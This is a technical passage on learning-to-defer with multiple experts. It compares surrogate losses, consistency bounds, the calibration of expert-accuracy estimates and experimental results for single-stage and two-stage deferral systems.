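The proof treats the split into two-class problems as a case of error-correcting output codes, an older technique for multiclass learning. A coding matrix has one row for each possible true label and one column for each two-class problem, and its entries give the correct answers, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The expert columns depend on what the experts answered, so each combination of answers has its own matrix. If expert 1 answers class 1 and expert 2 answers class 3, the matrix is:

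| True label | Class 1? | Class 2? | Class 3? | Expert 1 right? | Expert 2 right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Multiplying each entry in the true label's row by the matching score, applying φ and adding up gives L_OvA.

The argument so far covers one input at a time. To extend it to Bayes consistency, Verma and colleagues assume that the model can be any measurable function, so a single model can reach the minimum at every input. This condition is called minimizability, and Verma acknowledges that it leaves a gap between theory and practice.

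Montreuil and colleagues also note that the analysis gives no explicit bound on the excess deferral loss. For the logistic loss, a short derivation gives one. Let e_i be the error in option i's output. By Pinsker's inequality, that error adds at least 2e_i² to the expected loss. Suppose the system picks option b although option a is better. Then b's output is at least as high as a's, so their true probabilities differ by at most |e_a| + |e_b|, which is at most the square root of 2(e_a² + e_b²). Averaging over inputs shows that a surrogate risk within ε of its minimum guarantees an expected deferral loss within √ε of its minimum.

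In the running example, the smallest increase in surrogate loss that leads to wrongly answering class 1 is 0.011, which occurs when class 1 and expert 1 both have an output of 0.65. For that increase, the bound on the extra error is 0.105, and the actual extra error is 0.1. The number of experts does not appear in the bound, but ε is the sum of the errors on all K + J problems, so it will tend to grow as experts are added.

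### Two ways to state an expert's accuracy

With one-vs-all training, the estimate of α_j is the sigmoid of one score:

t_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_j)).

With softmax training, the estimate takes more work. The ideal output for expert j is α_j / (1 + A), where A is the total expert accuracy. Adding these outputs over all experts gives A / (1 + A), which leaves 1 / (1 + A) for the classes. Dividing an expert's output by this remainder recovers the accuracy:

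t_j = q_{K+j} / (1 − Σ_i q_{K+i}).

Verma and colleagues find two faults in this formula. Like the single-expert version, it has no upper limit. It also contains the outputs of all the other experts, so an error in one output may affect the stated accuracies of the rest. In the running example, suppose expert 2's output is too high by 0.1 while expert 1's is correct. The denominator falls from 0.455 to 0.355, and expert 1's stated accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

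The spreading is less direct than the formula suggests. Its denominator is the total output of the classes, and every softmax output has the same normalising factor, which cancels. The estimate is therefore also equal to

t_j = exp(d_j) / Σ_k exp(g_k),

in which the other experts' scores do not appear. Expert 2's output can be 0.1 too high because the classes have lost 0.1, as above, or because expert 2's own score is too high and all the other outputs have shrunk in proportion. Only the first error affects expert 1:

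| Quantity | Ideal | Extra 0.1 comes from the classes | Only expert 2's score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of all classes together | 0.455 | 0.355 | 0.396 |
| Output of expert 1 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.277 |
| Output of expert 2 | 0.227 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Stated accuracy of expert 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Stated accuracy of expert 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

In a softmax system, every expert's stated accuracy is calculated by dividing by the same sum over the class scores, Σ_k exp(g_k), so an error in that sum affects all the experts. If the sum is 20% too low, every stated accuracy is 25% too high. The stated accuracies may therefore all be too high, or all too low, while the experts' ranking is still correct. The formula for one expert's accuracy doesn't include the other experts' scores, but experts still influence one another during training, because each expert who is right changes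 the gradient on the class scores.

Without the conversion, the raw softmax output is a poor estimate of the expert's accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick tested it on CIFAR-10 with one expert, who was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. The raw output had an ECE of 37.15%, compared with 3.32% for the converted softmax estimate and 1.68% for one-vs-all. The theory predicts an error of about this size. The ideal raw output for a perfect expert is 1/2, which is 0.5 too low. This applies to 70% of the images, so it accounts for 35 percentage points of the error. With more experts, the raw outputs are even lower.

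One-vs-all has the opposite weakness. Softmax training gives class probabilities exp(g_k) / Σ_i exp(g_i), which always sum to one, whereas the one-vs-all class outputs in the training example are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Two classes cannot both have a probability above one half. Montreuil and colleagues object that when several class outputs exceed 0.5, the largest of them is not a reliable number to compare with an expert's. (The asymmetric softmax, a later loss, gives valid probabilities for both the classes and the experts.)

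Verma checked how often this happens, using a single-expert system trained on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and ambiguous synthetic ones with more than one valid label. The simulated expert was perfect on the ordinary digits and guessed on the ambiguous ones. About 1% of the test images had two class outputs above one half, as did 0.4% of images from an unrelated dataset. These rates are low, but they include only the most obvious violations and leave out others that are just as impossible, such as three class outputs of 0.45.

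### Tests on CIFAR-10

Verma and colleagues compared the two losses in 2023, averaging over three training runs with different random seeds. Their first simulation used between 4 and 20 copies of one expert, who was right 70% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other five. Average ECE across the experts stayed at about 2% with one-vs-all training and was about 4.5% with softmax. Before computing the ECE, they capped softmax estimates at 1, which understates the softmax loss's calibration error. For example, an estimate of 4 for an expert with an accuracy of 0.7 counts as an error of 0.3 instead of 3.3.

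The better-calibrated system was not always more accurate. The one-vs-all system was more accurate with small pools of experts, but the softmax system was more accurate with 20 experts, even though its ECE was still worse. Verma and colleagues give inconsistent ranges for the one-vs-all advantage, with 12 or fewer experts in the text and 16 or fewer in the figure caption. They concede in the abstract that there are trade-offs in practice.

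Because the experts are copies, adding more of them does not change the Bayes rule's error rate, and it does not matter which one the system defers to. The simulation therefore tests whether a system can handle redundant experts, but does not test whether it can find the best expert in a varied pool.

The second simulation tested whether errors spread between experts. One of its four experts always guessed. The other three guessed on five classes, and their accuracy on the remaining five rose from 20% to 95% over successive runs. The guesser's true accuracy was 10% throughout, so the estimate for that expert should not have changed. With one-vs-all training, the guesser's ECE stayed low regardless of the others' accuracy. With softmax training, it rose with the others' accuracy, except for a dip at 80%.

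It is unclear whether this effect is minor or severe. Verma's 2022 thesis reports a very similar test in which the guesser's ECE under softmax training rose above 40%, while in the 2023 plot it stays below roughly 3%. The 2023 paper does not explain the difference. Both results support the claim that good experts can distort the estimate for a bad one.

Verma's thesis also tests smaller pools of stronger experts, with one to eight experts who were always right on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest. Average ECE tended to rise with pool size under softmax training, whereas it was roughly stable under one-vs-all. The softmax ECE did dip when the second expert was added. When each expert was instead always right on a different pair of classes, one-vs-all was again better calibrated, and the two systems had similar accuracy.

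Verma attributes the rise to the denominator of the softmax formula, which shrinks as experts are added. That cannot be the whole explanation, because each expert's output shrinks too, and at the ideal outputs the two effects cancel exactly.

### Skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech

The 2023 comparison of the softmax and mixture losses also included the one-vs-all loss. It covered skin lesions (the HAM10000 images), galaxies (Galaxy-Zoo) and hate speech in tweets, with 2 to 10 simulated experts.

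Verma and colleagues built the galaxy and hate-speech experts from the datasets' human annotations. The first expert guesses, the second uses an annotation 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, and most later ones follow the annotations more closely. HAM10000 has no individual annotations, so its experts are artificial dermatologists. One recognises melanomas 75% of the time and is right on other lesions 15% of the time. The pool also includes a neural network with access to patient data, and the last two experts are right 80% of the time on all lesions.

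On hate speech, one-vs-all was about as accurate as the other two losses. On skin lesions and galaxies it was clearly more accurate, and unlike the other two, it was never less accurate than a single classifier working without experts. It also had the lowest ECE on all three tasks.

This is better evidence for one-vs-all than the CIFAR-10 simulations, because the experts differ and the system has to choose among them. But it covers at most ten experts, and the later ones are generally better than the earlier ones. There are exceptions on galaxies and hate speech, where the eighth expert always follows the annotations and the ninth does so only half the time, so Verma and colleagues are not quite right to describe each added expert as more accurate than the last. Because quality changes along with the number of experts, either can cause a change in accuracy along the curve.

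The mixture loss had by far the worst calibration, which Verma and colleagues attribute to its inconsistency. A simpler reason is that its weights sum to one over the whole team, so two experts who are each right 80% of the time cannot both have a weight of 0.8. Because the weights do not estimate accuracy, a high ECE is little evidence of how well the system was trained.

Verma and colleagues suggest that one-vs-all may be more accurate because it is better calibrated. A single-expert test in the thesis gives some support for this. Verma took a trained one-vs-all system and applied temperature scaling to the expert's score, dividing it by a constant chosen on held-out data, and accuracy rose slightly. Adjusting that score changes how the expert compares with the classes, and so which cases the system defers. The 2023 paper also uses the stated accuracies to select a set of experts to consult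 together, using a method called conformal inference.

The reversal at 20 experts is evidence against calibration as a full explanation. A deferral decision also depends on the classifier's confidence, which the ECE of the experts does not measure. In the CIFAR-10 test with an expert who was perfect on seven classes, the classifier's estimate of its own accuracy was less well calibrated than the estimate of the expert's accuracy under both losses. With one-vs-all, the ECE was 6.92% for the classifier and 1.68% for the expert. With softmax, it was 7.92% and 3.32%.

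## What the guarantees promise for a model of limited capacity

The Bayes consistency of the softmax and one-vs-all losses assumes that the model can minimize the surrogate loss at each input separately. A real network uses one set of weights for all inputs, so improving the fit on some inputs can worsen it on others, and the weights with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the ones that give the fewest mistakes. Bayes consistency also does not give an error rate for a model trained on a finite number of examples.

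### A linear model that learns the wrong rule

Suppose each input x is a single number, +1 in 40% of cases and −1 in 60%. There are two classes and one expert. The true label is always class 1, and the expert is wrong at +1 and right at −1. The score for each class and for the expert is a weight times x, with no constant term, so the option that ranks first at +1 ranks last at −1.

Some models in this class make no mistakes. If class 1 has the largest weight and the expert the smallest, the system answers class 1 at +1 and defers at −1, and both choices are right. Minimising the softmax loss gives different weights (only differences between weights matter, so class 2 can have weight 0):

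| Option | Weight | Output at +1 | Output at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (true) | −0.47 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Class 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Expert | −1.17 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The system defers correctly at −1 but predicts class 2 at +1, so its error rate is 40%. The training problem is convex and these weights are its global minimum, so neither better optimisation nor more data would lower it.

The cause is the term −log q_y, which the softmax loss includes even on cases that the system rightly defers. Every perfect model ranks class 1 last at −1, which doesn't affect the decision but adds to the surrogate loss. Scaling up a perfect model's weights therefore drives the loss to infinity, whereas it would drive an ordinary cross-entropy to zero. One-vs-all training fails in the same way, again with an error rate of 40%. It gives class 1 a weight of −0.41 and class 2 a weight of +0.41, because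 class 1 is the right label more often at −1 than at +1.

### Two guarantees for a fixed model class

Let H be the model class, the set of functions that a given architecture can represent. A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if minimising it within H finds a model that makes no deferral errors whenever H contains one. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the softmax and one-vs-all losses lack this property, according to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024).

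The other guarantee covers every distribution, including those on which no model is perfect. Write R_def(h) for the expected deferral loss of a model h and R_L(h) for its surrogate risk, with a star for the lowest value within H. An H-consistency bound has the form

R_def(h) − R*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ Γ( R_L(h) − R*_L(H) + M_L(H) ),

where Γ is a concave, non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. It holds for every h in H, not only for the minimiser.

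The minimizability gap M_L(H) is R*_L(H) minus the average, over the inputs, of the lowest expected loss that any model in H could reach at each input alone. In the linear example, the lowest softmax loss is 0 at +1 and 2 · log 2 ≈ 1.39 at −1, for an average of 0.83. The best single model has a loss of 1.58, so the gap is 0.75. The gap is zero when H contains all functions, so an H-consistency bound implies Bayes consistency.

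But an H-consistency bound does not imply realizable H-consistency. The softmax loss has such a bound for the linear class above. At the trained model, the excess surrogate loss is zero, but the gap of 0.75 remains on the right-hand side of the bound. With one expert, the bound derived below then permits an excess error of 2 · √0.75 ≈ 1.73, which is too large to rule anything out. This cannot happen with cross-entropy in ordinary classification, because scaling up a perfect model sends both the loss and the gap to zero.

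The reverse implication fails too. The loss −log(q_y + Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · q_{K+j}) extends a single-expert loss of Mozannar and colleagues to several experts. If the option with the highest output is wrong, it holds at least 1/(K + J) of the total output, so the loss on that example cannot be close to zero. A model whose loss approaches zero therefore makes almost no mistakes, and the loss is realizable H-consistent for any class closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class.

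Now suppose that two labels are equally likely and that two experts always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The loss is lowest when each label has an output of 0.3 and the experts have 0.4 between them. If the experts share this equally, each has only 0.2, so the system predicts a label instead of deferring and is wrong half the time instead of 30% of the time. The excess surrogate loss can therefore be zero while the excess error is 0.2, so no H-consistency bound can hold.

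### The bound for the softmax family

Mao and colleagues proved an H-consistency bound in 2023 for the whole family ℓ(y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ(K + j), which contains the softmax loss. They assume that the base loss ℓ already has a bound for ordinary classification with some function Γ. If each cost c_j lies between a lower limit c̲_j and an upper limit c̄_j, then

R_def(h) − R*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ (J + 1 − Σ_j c̲_j) · Γ( [R_L(h) − R*_L(H) + M_L(H)] / (J + 1 − Σ_j c̄_j) ).

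The left side is the excess deferral loss plus its gap. If the model class can produce every decision at every input, this equals the excess loss over the best possible system, not just over the best system in H. The numerator on the right is the part of the surrogate loss that training can reduce, plus the surrogate's gap, which training cannot reduce. The two factors containing J are the largest and smallest possible sums of the weights 1 and 1 − c_j. For plain error, the costs range from 0 to 1, so the first factor is J + 1 and the second is 1.

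*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides the expert's cost by one plus the fee, to keep costs that include a fee within the required range of 0 to 1. Anyone who does this has to divide the classifier's error by the same number. In the running example with a fee of 0.15, expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.45 and the classifier 0.40, so the classifier should answer. Dividing only the expert's cost lowers it to 0.39, and the system defers.

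For log loss, Γ(t) = √(2t), and the published bound is √2 · (J + 1) times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The derivation is short. At one input x, let r be the excess deferral loss and Δ the excess surrogate loss, and let Q = 1 + A be the sum of all the weights η_k and α_j. Dividing the weights by Q gives a probability distribution over K + J labels. Under that distribution, the excess classification error is r/Q and the excess log loss is Δ/Q, so the bound for ordinary classification gives

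r/Q ≤ √(2Δ/Q),  or  r ≤ Q · √(2Δ/Q).

Mao and colleagues replace the Q in front by its largest value, J + 1, and the Q inside the root by its smallest, 1, which gives √2 · (J + 1) · √Δ. But Q has the same value in both places, so cancelling first gives a tighter bound, r ≤ √(2QΔ), which is at most √(2(J + 1)) · √Δ. Because the square root is concave, both bounds still hold after averaging over the inputs.

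For log loss, one can remove J altogether. Suppose that the best option has weight a and the system picks one with weight b. The smallest excess loss for which this can happen occurs when the two options have equal outputs. It is a · log(a/m) + b · log(b/m), where m is the average of a and b, and by Pinsker's inequality this is at least (a − b)² / (2(a + b)). No weight exceeds 1, so a + b is at most 2, and

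r = a − b ≤ 2√Δ

for any number of experts. In the earlier calculation for the running example, Δ was 0.0039 and the true extra error 0.1. For that Δ, the three bounds are 0.26, 0.15 and 0.12.

| Constant | J = 2 | J = 20 | Excess surrogate loss that guarantees an excess error of at most 0.05, J = 2 | The same, J = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 · (J + 1) | 4.24 | 29.7 | 0.00014 | 0.0000028 |
| √(2(J + 1)) | 2.45 | 6.48 | 0.00042 | 0.000060 |
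| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 |

Montreuil and colleagues say their loss has an advantage over earlier ones because its constant need not grow with J, the number of experts. For the softmax loss, however, the growth comes from the proof, so it is not evidence that large pools of experts harm training. The evidence for that comes from tests in which accuracy fell as experts were added. Extra experts can still do harm when the constant is fixed, because Δ itself will usually rise with J, as in the one-vs-all bound.

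### Finite data

The bound so far assumes that R_L(h) is known, but training only shows the average loss on a sample. Let ĥ be the model in H with the lowest average surrogate loss on N independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with costs anywhere in [0, 1],

R_def(ĥ) − R*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ (J + 1) · Γ( 4 · Rad_N + 2B · √(log(2/δ) / (2N)) + M_L(H) ).

Rad_N is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the losses of models in H can match random noise on N examples. It is larger for more flexible classes. B is an upper limit on the surrogate loss of a single example. (In the published statement, the gap on the left is that of the surrogate. It should be that of the deferral loss, since the proof inserts a sampling bound into the earlier theorem.)

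The log loss is unbounded unless the scores are bounded. If every score lies between −Λ and Λ, one can take B = (J + 1) · (2Λ + log(K + J)). For ten classes, two experts and Λ = 5, B is about 37. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.45. Even with a constant of 2, which is smaller than the published one, this makes the bound on the excess error about 1.35, before adding anything for the complexity of the network or the gap. For this term to contribute only 0.05 to the bound, one would need roughly 26 billion examples.

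The formula is more useful for showing trade-offs. Tighter limits on the scores reduce B and the complexity, but they also change the gap and can raise the lowest loss the model can reach. Adding experts loosens the bound, but a good new expert lowers R*_def(H), the best error rate available. Mao and colleagues point to this second trade-off, but their experiments with one to three experts show only the benefit, with accuracy rising with each added expert when the cost was plain error.

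With fees of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 for the three experts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.7% with one expert, 76.3% with two and 76.4% with all three. The 0.1-point gain from the third expert is smaller than the standard deviation across three runs, which was about half a point. Accuracy is an incomplete measure, since a system trained with fees should sometimes give up accuracy to avoid them. In the separate CIFAR-10 test with two specialists, the 2023 loss reached 92.2% and one-vs-all 91.4%, which Mao and colleagues call comparable.

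### A loss that gives credit to any right option

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, set out to combine both guarantees in one loss for several experts. As in their earlier work, they begin by rewriting the deferral loss, with f(x) as the chosen option among K + J:

L_def = (Σ_j c_j + 1 − J) · 1{f ≠ y} + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1{f ≠ y and f ≠ K + j}.

One can check this case by case. If f is the true class, every indicator is 0. If f is a wrong class, every indicator is 1 and the weights add up to 1. If the system asks expert i, only expert i's term drops out of the second sum, leaving c_i.

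The difference from the 2023 version is the joint condition in the second sum, "neither the true class nor expert j". To make the loss smooth, Mao and colleagues replace each indicator with a decreasing function Ψ of the total output on the options that would satisfy the system:

L_Ψ = (Σ_j c_j + 1 − J) · Ψ(q_y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · Ψ(q_y + q_{K+j}).

With Ψ(u) = 1 − u, the terms in q_y collect into a single one. Its total weight is Σ_j c_j + 1 − J + Σ_j (1 − c_j) = 1, so

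L = 1 − q_y − Σ_j (1 − c_j) · q_{K+j}.

For plain error, this loss is one minus the total output on the true class and all the experts who were right. In the earlier training example, with outputs of 0.332 for class 1, 0.300 for expert 1 and 0.201 for expert 2, the loss is 0.668 if neither expert is right, 0.368 if only expert 1 is, and 0.167 if both are. The loss can approach zero in all three cases, and how the output is divided among the right options doesn't affect it.

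This solves the linear example. Scaling up a perfect model's scores sends q_1 to 1 at +1 and q_1 + q_d to 1 at −1, so the loss tends to zero. When the system errs, its top option is wrong and has an output of at least 1/(K + J), so the deferral error on every example is at most K + J times the surrogate loss. A surrogate risk near zero therefore guarantees an error rate near zero.

The same idea gives the H-consistency bound. At one input, let w_i be the weight of option i, meaning η_k or α_j, and let a be the largest weight. The excess surrogate loss is Σ_i q_i · (a − w_i). If the system picks option b, that sum is at least q_b · (a − w_b), hence at least the excess deferral loss divided by K + J. For classes that can produce any combination of scores at an input, the bound is therefore linear:

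R_def(h) − R*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ (K + J) · (R_L(h) − R*_L(H) + M_L(H)).

With 10 classes, the constant is 12 for 2 experts and 30 for 20 experts. With 200 classes and 2 experts, it is 202, so the number of classes can affect the constant much more than the number of experts does.

The 2025 loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u is equivalent to a member of the 2023 family, the one with the mean absolute error as its base, 1 − q_y + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · (1 − q_{K+j}). The two differ only by Σ_j (1 − c_j), which does not depend on the model, so they have the same gradients and the same minimisers. The 2025 paper's summary table lists the 2023 family as not realizable H-consistent, which is true of the log-loss member but not of this one. The 2023 paper gives a constant of K for this member, but the correct constant is K + J.

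### Which versions keep the guarantee

For two or more experts, the theorem on realizable H-consistency requires a hypothesis class closed under scaling and a function Ψ(u) that tends to 0 as u approaches 1 and to 1 as u approaches 0. The condition on Ψ excludes Ψ(u) = −log u. When two experts are correct, the first weight in L_Ψ is −1, so the logarithm would make the loss decrease without bound as the output for the true class approaches 0.

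Mao and colleagues state that the theorem covers the generalised cross-entropy, Ψ(u) = 1 − u^a up to a constant factor, for every exponent a > 0. However, their proof assumes that the loss is never negative, and when a < 1 it can be negative if two experts are right on the same case. With a = 0.7 and an output of one half on each expert, the loss is −1 + 2 · (1 − 0.5^0.7) ≈ −0.23. Giving the whole output to one of them is an equally good decision, but the loss is then 0.

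In a variant of the linear example, this becomes a real failure. The two labels are equally likely everywhere. Both experts are right at −1, which now makes up 90% of cases, and only expert 1 is right at +1. A model that ranks expert 1 first and expert 2 last at +1 makes no mistakes, but every such model has a surrogate risk above −0.02. Giving both experts the same large negative weight and both classes a weight of zero lowers the risk to about −0.17, but the system then predicts the label itself at +1 instead of deferring, and is wrong there half the time. When several experts can be right on the same case, Ψ(u) = 1 − u is the safe choice.

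### Easier problems give better rates

A square-root bound is weak when the excess surrogate loss is small. An excess of 0.0001 still allows an extra error of 0.02 under the bound 2√Δ. The worst case, though, needs inputs at which the best two options are almost equally good. Mao and colleagues therefore also study low-noise distributions, on which such inputs are rare. Let γ(x) be the difference between the largest and second-largest of all the η_k(x) and α_j(x). The assumption is that, for some constant C and some θ between 0 and 1,

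P(γ(X) ≤ t) ≤ C · t^{θ/(1−θ)} for all t > 0.

If some model in H also matches the best possible deferral loss, a square-root bound improves to one with exponent 1/(2 − θ). The exponent is 1/2 at θ = 0 and 2/3 at θ = 1/2, and it approaches 1 as θ approaches 1, where the margin γ has a positive lower bound. In this last case, if every wrong choice raises the deferral loss by at least 0.1, the softmax bound r² ≤ 4Δ implies r ≤ 40Δ, so an excess of 0.0001 allows an extra error of at most 0.004.

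The improvement helps losses with square-root bounds but not Ψ(u) = 1 − u, whose bound is already linear. The assumption behind it also fails for every positive θ if two identical experts are the best option on some share of the inputs, because γ is zero there, even though it makes no difference which of the two is chosen.

### The 2025 experiments

Mao and colleagues compared the loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u against two baselines on four image datasets, using a small residual network and five runs each. One baseline was the softmax loss, and the other, from Verma and colleagues, was presumably one-vs-all, since their softmax loss would duplicate the first. One of the two experts was right on every image from the first 30% of the classes, the other was right on every image from the next 30%, and both were wrong on everything else.

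| Dataset | Accuracy: one-vs-all | Softmax | New loss | Coverage: one-vs-all | Softmax | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 62.9% | 66.6% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 64.9% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 49.2% | 34.4% |
| SVHN | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 64.7% | 78.9% | 27.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 47.0% | 45.6% | 21.7% |

The gains over the better baseline are between 0.2 and 0.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet the gain is less than half the standard deviation across runs. Mao and colleagues claim only that the new loss matches the accuracy of the others here.

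Coverage, the share of cases that the classifier answers itself, differs far more. On SVHN the softmax system answered 79% of the images itself and the new one 27%, at almost the same accuracy. The Bayes rule explains how both can be good. A specialist is right whenever the label falls within its range, so its accuracy α_j(x) is the sum of the class probabilities over that range, which is at least as high as the probability of any single class in it. Deferring is therefore at least as good as answering with one of those classes, but on a clear image both options are almost certain to be right. An ideal system that defers in such near-ties would answer about 40% of CIFAR-10 itself, close to the 38.8% with the new loss.

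These near-ties exist only because asking an expert was free. If the experts are people, or large models with a price per query, the difference between 79% and 27% coverage could decide whether the system is worth running. The cost c_j then has to include the fee, and comparing accuracy alone would not show the difference in coverage.

The last experiment tests the realizable case. Mao and colleagues drew inputs from a mixture of Gaussians and picked a random linear model to define the right decisions. When that model answered, its answer became the true label. When it deferred, the label was random and only the expert it chose was right. A linear model with no errors therefore exists. The new loss came close to 100% accuracy with both a = 0.7 and a = 1, while neither baseline found a nearly error-free model. This simulation could not have revealed the problem with a = 0.7, because at most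 one expert is right on any case.

The result confirms the theory on data built to satisfy its assumption. A model that never errs is seldom possible on real tasks with ambiguous inputs and fallible experts. The loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u also gives weak gradients and did poorly in some later benchmarks.

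## Training only the deferral rule over fixed predictors

The losses described so far train the classifier and the deferral rule together. This is often impractical because the predictor may be a commercial language model with closed weights, a network that would take weeks or months to retrain, or a deployed product whose behaviour must not change. Two-stage training keeps the predictor fixed and learns only when to pass a case to an expert. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) gives surrogate losses with consistency guarantees for this setting.

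### The two-stage deferral loss

Call the fixed predictor option 0, with cost c_0 = 1{h(x) ≠ y}, and let expert j be option j with cost c_j as before. The two-stage deferral loss is

L_def = Σ_{j=0}^{J} c_j · 1{r(x) = j}.

Training only the deferral rule uses the earlier deferral loss with the predictor h held fixed. A single option, predicting with h, replaces the K classes, so the deferral rule chooses among J + 1 options instead of K + J. The Bayes rule picks the option with the lowest expected cost E(c_j | x).

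For plain error, let α_0(x) be the probability that the predictor is right, which is η_k(x) when it predicts class k. If it predicts class 1 in the running example, its accuracy is 0.6 and the experts' accuracies are 0.7 and 0.5, so expert 1 is the best option. If it predicts the less likely class 2, its accuracy is only 0.3, and even expert 2 is a better choice.

The deferral rule should therefore use the accuracy of the actual predictor, not of the best possible one. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) obscures this point by stating the rule with the lowest cost that any model in the predictor's class could reach. Suppose the predictor names class 2 and has an expected cost of 0.70, while expert 1, who charges a fee of 0.15, has an expected cost of 0.45. The best classifier would have an expected cost of 0.40, so the paper's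 rule keeps the case, even though deferring to expert 1 would have a lower expected cost than using the actual predictor.

The simplest way to approximate the Bayes rule is to estimate each option's error separately. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision-making, describes a common method for one expert, which fits a classifier and a second model that predicts when the human errs, then uses either the classifier or the human, whichever has the lower estimated error. Minimizing a surrogate loss instead trains one model to compare all the options directly.

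Either way, the second stage needs examples that were not used to train the predictor. A large network may get almost all its training examples right, so c_0 would be zero on nearly all of them. The deferral rule would then learn to defer far too rarely.

### The 2023 losses

Exactly one option answers each case, so the deferral loss equals Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1{r(x) ≠ j} plus an amount that does not depend on r. Replacing each indicator with a smooth multiclass loss ℓ over the J + 1 options gives the surrogate of Mao and colleagues:

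L = 1{h(x) = y} · ℓ(0) + Σ_{j=1}^{J} (1 − c_j) · ℓ(j).

With log loss and plain error, the surrogate loss is the sum of −log q_j over every option that is correct. The ideal outputs q_j are proportional to the options' accuracies. In the running example, with a predictor that predicts class 1, they are 0.33 for the predictor, 0.39 for expert 1 and 0.28 for expert 2.

These outputs determine only the ratios between the accuracies, so they would be the same if all three accuracies were half as large. The single-stage softmax loss avoids this ambiguity because the class probabilities sum to one, which fixes the scale. A two-stage system that has to report how often an expert is right needs a separate estimate of that accuracy.

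Mao and colleagues give two versions that differ in how they score option 0. The score-based version uses the predictor's own highest class score. If that score is 2.0 in the running example, the experts' ideal scores are 2.15 and 1.82. The predictor-rejector version sets option 0's score to zero and gives expert j the score −r_j(x). The system defers to the expert with the smallest r_j if that value is not positive. The ideal values here are r_1 = −0.15 and r_2 = 0.18, so both versions choose expert 1. The predictor-rejector version is easier to use with a closed predictor because it requires only the predicted label, not class scores.

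Let ε_1 be the excess log loss of the predictor and ε_2 that of the deferral rule, and suppose the minimizability gaps are zero. The published bound for both versions is then

excess deferral loss ≤ √(2ε_1) + √2 · (1 + Σ_j w̄_j) · √(ε_2 / Σ_j w̲_j),

where w̲_j and w̄_j are the lower and upper limits of 1 − c_j. For plain error every lower limit is zero, so the formula divides by zero and promises nothing. The loss itself is sound. The comparison of two options that gave 2√Δ for the single-stage softmax loss works here too, and replaces the whole second term with 2√ε_2 for any number of experts.

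The term √(2ε_1) covers the predictor's shortfall against the best classifier, which two-stage training cannot reduce. It also includes the predictor's mistakes on cases that the system defers, although those mistakes do no harm. The relevant term for training only the deferral rule is 2√ε_2, which compares the system with the best deferral rule over the same predictor.

In their experiments, Mao and colleagues used a very small residual network as the predictor, another as the deferral rule, and three increasingly large networks as experts. The table gives system accuracy, averaged over three runs:

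| Dataset and cost | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, error only | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN, error plus fee | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10, error only | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| CIFAR-10, error plus fee | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

The fees on SVHN were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and those on CIFAR-10 were the same as in the single-stage test. With fees, the third expert added only 0.1 points on each dataset. As in the single-stage test, each new expert was a larger network, so the experts' quality rose with their number. There was no competing two-stage method to compare with.

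### Constant costs and costs based on error

Mao and colleagues proved that these losses are realizable H-consistent if each expert has a constant cost β_j, whether the expert is right or wrong. This guarantee is narrow because, when the costs are positive, a system has zero loss only if its predictor never errs and it never defers.

It can hold because the weights, 1 for the predictor and 1 − β_j for expert j, are then the same at every input. The constant rule r_j = −log(1 − β_j) therefore minimises the predictor-rejector loss at every input, and it never defers. However, the deferral model must be able to represent constants, and the published condition, closure under scaling, does not ensure that. One counterexample has a linear rule without a constant term, one expert with a fee of 0.3, and a predictor that is always right on the inputs (1, 0), (10, 1) and (1, 1). The rule r = x_1 never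 defers on these inputs. But if (1, 1) makes up 0.1% of cases and the other two inputs are equally common, the linear rule that minimises the surrogate defers on (1, 1).

With costs based on error, the guarantee fails even for models with a constant term. Suppose x is a single number, there is one expert, and the expert's score minus the predictor's is a linear function d(x) = b + vx:

| Input | Share of cases | Who is right | d(x) = 1 − 2x | d(x) at the surrogate's minimum |
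|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 12% | Expert only | 1 | 0.53 |
| x = 1 | 8% | Predictor only | −1 | 0.48 |
| x = 10 | 80% | Both | −19 | −0.01 |

The system defers when d(x) is positive, so the rule d(x) = 1 − 2x makes no errors. The rule that minimises the 2023 log loss defers at x = 1 and is wrong on 8% of cases. At x = 10 either choice is right, but the loss there is −log q_0 − log q_1, which is lowest when q_0 and q_1 are equal. Minimising the loss therefore pulls d(10) towards zero, which flattens the line until it no longer separates the other two inputs.

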